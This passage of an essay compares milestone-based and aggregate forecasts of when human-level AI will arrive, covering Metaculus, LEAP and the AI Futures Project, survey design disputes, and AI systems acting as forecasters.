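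AI's abilities appear to be uneven. If machines are strongest where a computer can check the answer, forecasts based on how hard tasks are for humans should give dates that are too late for mathematics and coding and too early for jobs full of physical or unpredictable work. The record mostly fits this pattern. In mid-2025, some of LEAP's more optimistic panelists argued that FrontierMath scores would rise quickly because the answers are easy to check and developers can train models on such problems. Revenue fits the pattern less well, because it has grown faster than forecasters expected even though businesses are buying AI for plenty of messy work.

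Questions with clear answers are the easiest to score, so most graded forecasts concern the kind of task on which AI improves fastest. The finding that almost everyone underestimated AI may therefore not hold for obstacles that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

Critics are often accused of raising the standard each time AI meets it. This can't be why AI still falls short of HLMI, because the survey team hasn't changed the definition. It could explain why a milestone seems less important after AI reaches it, but only if people thought it was important beforehand, and few forecasters write down how important they think a milestone is in advance.

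METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters in advance how various results would change their estimates of the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. They said that AI beating people on RE-Bench would barely change their estimates, because many already expected it by 2027. By the end of 2025 the best score was 1.13, above the human baseline of 1, so anyone who barely changed their estimate after that result was being consistent. They said they would give more weight to AI outperforming human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. After that result, the median expert would put the chance at 20.5% and the median superforecaster at 18%.

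Forecasting milestones accurately doesn't seem to settle what they imply about human-level AI. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Two people like them could agree on every benchmark score for the next five years and still disagree about AGI, because one thinks benchmarks are a much better guide to it than the other does.

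## Comparing milestone-based dates with aggregate forecasts

Researchers can also ask a large group when human-level AI will arrive and combine the answers, without splitting it into parts. Most of these aggregate forecasts are later than the milestone-based dates, in some cases by more than twenty years. The difference comes partly from real disagreement about AI and partly from people answering different questions.

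### The dates side by side

In December 2026 the median on Metaculus's "general AI" question was 15 April 2030. LEAP's dates, from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 round, are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The oldest aggregates below come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which teams of experts and superforecasters argued about their forecasts for four months. Hadshar wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute.

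| Made | Forecaster | What has to arrive | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | About 1,900 people on Metaculus | One system that passes four tests, including robotics and a long Turing test | April 2030 |
| Spring 2026 | LEAP's superforecasters | AI that outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Spring 2026 | LEAP's experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
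| October 2022 | Tournament experts | One system that passes four tests, without robotics | 2046 |
| October 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | The same | 2060 |
| **From milestones** | | | |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI that can do all white-collar work | Around the start of 2028, on the same condition |
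| October 2025 | Khoja | A score above 95% on Hendrycks and colleagues' profile | End of 2028 |
| 2023 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Affordable AI for nearly all valuable work, in large-scale use | None given; 0.4% chance by 2043 |

(ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI, from its 2023 round, is close to LEAP's dates.)

Using milestones doesn't automatically produce early dates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, in the last row, used them and were more sceptical than any of the groups. A forecaster's beliefs about each milestone matter more than the method.

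### Six years of the Metaculus median

Metaculus opened its question in August 2020, so its median has the longest continuous history. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the median in 2020 was 50 years away. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the 2023 median.

| When | Median |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 |
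| October 2022 | 2040 |
| 2023 | 2031 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |
| December 2026 | April 2030 |

Most of the early drop in the median forecast came before ChatGPT, which often gets the credit for it. One of the tournament's teams noted in 2022 that the median had dropped 15 years in recent months, to 2042, and pointed to GPT-3 and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament closed.

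A forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she expects to give an earlier date next year, she should give it now. A median that moves the same way for so long therefore suggests that people were reacting too slowly. But extrapolating the fall would also have been a mistake. At the 2020–2023 rate, the median date would have equalled the current date within about a year. Instead it levelled off and eventually moved further into the future.

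The Metaculus median in February 2025 was 4 April 2030, eleven days earlier than it is now. In the 22 months between, it moved to 2033 and then back to 2030. Over the same period AI went from failing most of FrontierMath to proving famous conjectures, so the median seems to depend on something other than AI's progress in mathematics.

That may well be the robotics test. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind. It also considers it too lax because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, and a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs. As with Metaculus's easier question, forecasters also have to guess when someone will run the tests.

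### Definitions, people and conditions

The tournament is a fairly clean test of how much forecasts depend on who answers. When it closed on 31 October 2022, Metaculus's median was 2040, while the tournament's experts said 2046 and its superforecasters 2060. 80,000 Hours treats the two definitions as the same, but the tournament's used the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* where Metaculus's uses robotics. That should have made the tournament's target easier and its dates earlier. So the definition doesn't explain the twenty-year gap between Metaculus and the superforecasters, which came from who was asked or how the organisers questioned them.

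Superforecasters also disagree with each other. In January 2023, the Samotsvety group gave AGI a 63% chance by 2050. The tournament's superforecasters had given about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. The questions differ and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but Samotsvety's members had also spent much more time on AI. By 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave a date only three years earlier than its experts did.

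Definitions can matter even more. ESPAI's respondents put full automation of labour 69 years after HLMI, though the two should arrive at about the same time. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would say AGI exists by 2050, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 when it was defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour.

Forecasters sometimes seem to ignore the definition they are given. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers defined "transformative AI" as a year of world economic growth above 15%. The 78 superforecasters gave a median 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and 3% to growth above 15% by 2100. The experts gave 16% and 10% on the same two questions. An event can't be less likely by a later deadline, so at least some people must have been thinking about AI in one question and about economic history in the other.

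The conditions attached to forecasts have a smaller effect, which can be roughly calculated. The median expert in LEAP gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Removing that condition moves the median date from 2050 to around 2057. The AI Futures Project's condition, that there is no deliberate slowdown, matters more over a short period. Someone who gives a slowdown a 30% chance, and thinks it would rule out the automation of white-collar work before 2028, would lower a 50% forecast of automation by then to 35%.

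Both conditions make the published dates earlier, so removing them wouldn't obviously bring the two forecasts together. Matching the definitions wouldn't obviously do so either, because AI that can do all white-collar work is close to LEAP's definition of AGI. The AI Futures Project expects the former around the start of 2028, while LEAP's median expert expects AGI in 2050. LEAP's panelists answered before the autumn proofs and METR's report on Anthropic, but six months of news is unlikely to explain a 22-year gap, so most of it must be real disagreement.

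### What happens after the benchmark

The disagreement could be about how fast AI will improve on things people can measure, or about how much those improvements mean for AGI. LEAP's answers help separate the two. The median expert expected an AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but did not expect AGI until 2050.

The best models may already have reached the eight-hour milestone, since their 50% horizon of a working week suggests an 80% horizon of about ten hours. If an expert accepts this but still thinks AGI will come twenty years after the milestone, her forecast moves from 2050 to about 2046. Her error about the benchmark therefore explains four of the 22 years, and the other 18 come from what she thinks must happen after the milestone.

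(This is only a rough division, since medians don't subtract neatly. It also gives the smallest share that pace could have. An expert who concluded that everything was moving faster would shorten the remaining twenty years as well.)

Lifland and Erdil disagree about how good a proxy benchmarks are. If they both predict the same FrontierMath score, the actual score gives no reason to prefer either view.

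In Epoch AI's survey, respondents who expected HLMI early and those who expected it late also disagreed somewhat about the pace of progress. The late group forecast the benchmarks only slightly better, and the difference could easily be chance, so a year of results gave almost no evidence about which group was right about HLMI.

To make progress, people like Lifland and Erdil would have to find a question to which they give different probabilities, probably one about a measure of useful work. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI early, and useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. AI revenue has grown faster than nearly everyone forecast, which is some evidence against that view. But revenue can also grow because very many people find AI slightly useful, which Erdil could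 accept without changing his date.

### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP's 23% figure for "rapid" progress has been misreported as the probability of that scenario. The question described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for the end of 2030 over three and a half pages, and panelists predicted what share of the panel would then choose each one as the best match for actual progress.

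titotal's post, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the two can be. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks that 86% of the panel would recognise it if it happened, and that 20% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. The organisers score answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects:

0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

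If they had scored by absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks most likely, though her belief about AI would still be 23%. titotal doubts that many panelists worked this out, and one superforecaster has admitted to answering the wrong question.

The organisers corrected the wording, including in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. They defended the question itself, saying that nobody can objectively score an answer about "rapid progress", whereas they can count the panel's votes in 2030. They also said that the report's main findings rest on several kinds of evidence. Both points are fair, but the 23% is still not a probability. titotal proposes asking for the probability as well and accepting that nobody can score that part.

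LEAP's AGI question has a much milder version of the problem. It asks for the chance that over half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, which is at least a probability. An expert might give AGI a 60% chance by some date, and think the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it if it exists and a 5% chance of wrongly agreeing that it exists if it doesn't. That expert should answer 56%, which is so close to 60% that the difference hardly matters.

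Another critic, writing under titotal's post, thought that even the slow scenario was far too ambitious, and gave AI less than one chance in a thousand of reaching its abilities by the end of 2030. That scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and unload dishwashers in some homes, though more slowly than people. The critic's estimate now looks badly overconfident, at least for the robots, since one company's machine has already folded clothes in 20 unfamiliar homes. Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes could also choose "slow" as the best match. The more reasonable worry is that people who read three ambitious scenarios will take the middle one as normal.

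### What an aggregate needs

An aggregate forecast is more useful than one person's opinion if the forecasters know different things. LEAP's panel has this advantage because its members come from several professions.

Their errors also have to be at least partly independent, or they won't cancel. Suppose each forecaster's date is typically off by 10 years, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of *n* forecasts is then

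10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*) years

Averaging 300 people's forecasts reduces the error to about seven months if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 7.1 years if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, averaging ten forecasts does almost as well, with an error of 7.4 years.

Forecasters' errors are probably strongly correlated, partly because they read each other. In the 2022 tournament, one team's rationale included a suggestion to defer somewhat to Metaculus and to Ajeya Cotra. Metaculus now lists the AI Futures Project's November update on its question page among the top factors bearing on the question. If the Metaculus median moves earlier, a reader who treats that as confirmation of the AI Futures forecast may be counting the same evidence twice.

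Adding forecasters can make an aggregate worse if they are much less accurate than the others. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared AI forecasting systems with a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters. A team of the ten best systems trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, and a team of all 274 systems trailed by 12 points.

The last requirement is that people who forecast well over months also forecast well over decades, which nobody has shown for AI. An aggregate can't test this soon, and its median date doesn't show the forecasters' reasons. LEAP partly addresses the lack of reasons by asking forecasters to write theirs down, and Murphy and colleagues had 1.7 million words of these explanations from the first three rounds. They also found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in forecasts and each expert's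 own uncertainty for the other half, so a great deal of uncertainty would remain even if the experts all agreed.

### What milestones need

A milestone forecast depends on having a reasonably complete list of milestones, being able to predict when each will be reached, and knowing how the list relates to human-level AI. Forecasters have often predicted quite well when benchmarks would be reached. Their lists go out of date quickly, though they can add to them. The link between the list and human-level AI is the weakest part, because Lifland and Erdil can use the same list and reach dates decades apart.

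Errors show up sooner in milestone-based dates than in aggregate forecasts. The AI Futures Project changed its dates three times in 2026, each time after comparing them with new measurements. LEAP's panelists changed their forecasts much less. Experts who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 raised their expected rating of AI's impact from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10.

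A forecast that responds quickly to new evidence isn't always better. The project's dates moved later in December 2025 and then earlier within four months, and anyone who had changed plans after each update would have wasted a lot of effort. Still, Lifland and colleagues said which measurements had changed their minds, so readers can disagree with them on specifics.

### Updating an aggregate with a milestone

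A forecaster can start with an aggregate forecast and use milestones to update it. For example, she could start with the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the LEAP median expert's answers.

She then estimates that, as of the spring, the eight-hour milestone had a 30% chance of being reached by the end of 2026 if AGI is coming by 2039, and a 10% chance if it isn't.

| | AGI by 2039 | No AGI by 2039 |
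|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of the milestone by the end of 2026 | 30% | 10% |
| The two multiplied | 6% | 8% |

If the milestone is reached early, her probability rises to 6 / (6 + 8), or 43%. If it isn't, her probability drops to 16%. Early success would change her estimate much more than failure would, because she had given success only a 14% chance.

Someone whose views are closer to Erdil's might put 12% where she puts 30%, because he thinks the milestone would be weak evidence about AGI. The same event would then raise his estimate only from 20% to 23%. The two can at least see that they disagree about whether the first figure should be 30% or 12%.

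If a 16-hour horizon follows a few months later, she should update much less than she did the first time, because an AI that reached eight hours early will probably reach 16 hours early whether or not AGI is near. Tripling the odds again would take her to 69%, which is too high. A different kind of milestone, such as AI running a months-long project without supervision, would be more informative. If LEAP publishes a new round after the milestone has been reached, she should start from the new figure without applying the update again, because the panelists will already have known about it.

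### AI systems as forecasters

The 30% and the 10% are conditional forecasts, which people find hard to make. AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, so they might eventually supply conditional forecasts too.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark. Good Judgment, which employs the superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten the market prices they were given.

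Live competitions answer the first objection. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer's Metaculus Cup, including first. In Wilson's comparison, the professionals led by 0.26 points, which was far too small to be significant, down from 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

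Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. Researchers there think the systems are improving gradually but are still behind superforecasters. They are running a new test.

Causal questions, such as whether a government-imposed pause would delay AGI, are harder still. Governments may be most likely to impose a pause when AGI already looks close, so pauses and early AGI would tend to occur together even if every pause caused a delay. The institute is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position after changing one thing.

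AI systems, like people, have underestimated AI progress. Earlier in the summer, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, but it solved one in September.

The best evidence on long-range forecasts is discouraging. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested 28 models on forecasting a range of possible values at several distances into the future. At the shortest distance, more capable models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.67. By the seventh distance, it had fallen to −0.42, so more capable models tended to do worse. They extended the top of their range to follow the current trend, and scored very badly when the trend broke. That approach might have worked well for AI progress so far, since people have mostly erred by expecting the trend to slow. It would fail if progress stalled,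 as forecasters with late dates expect.

Researchers can't easily check this on older questions, because the answers are already in the models' training data. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's review of the field, cites an experiment in which researchers told models to forecast as if the outcomes were unknown and found a 52% gap in their scores. A fair test of a twenty-year forecast would take twenty years, and the model that made it will be out of use by then.
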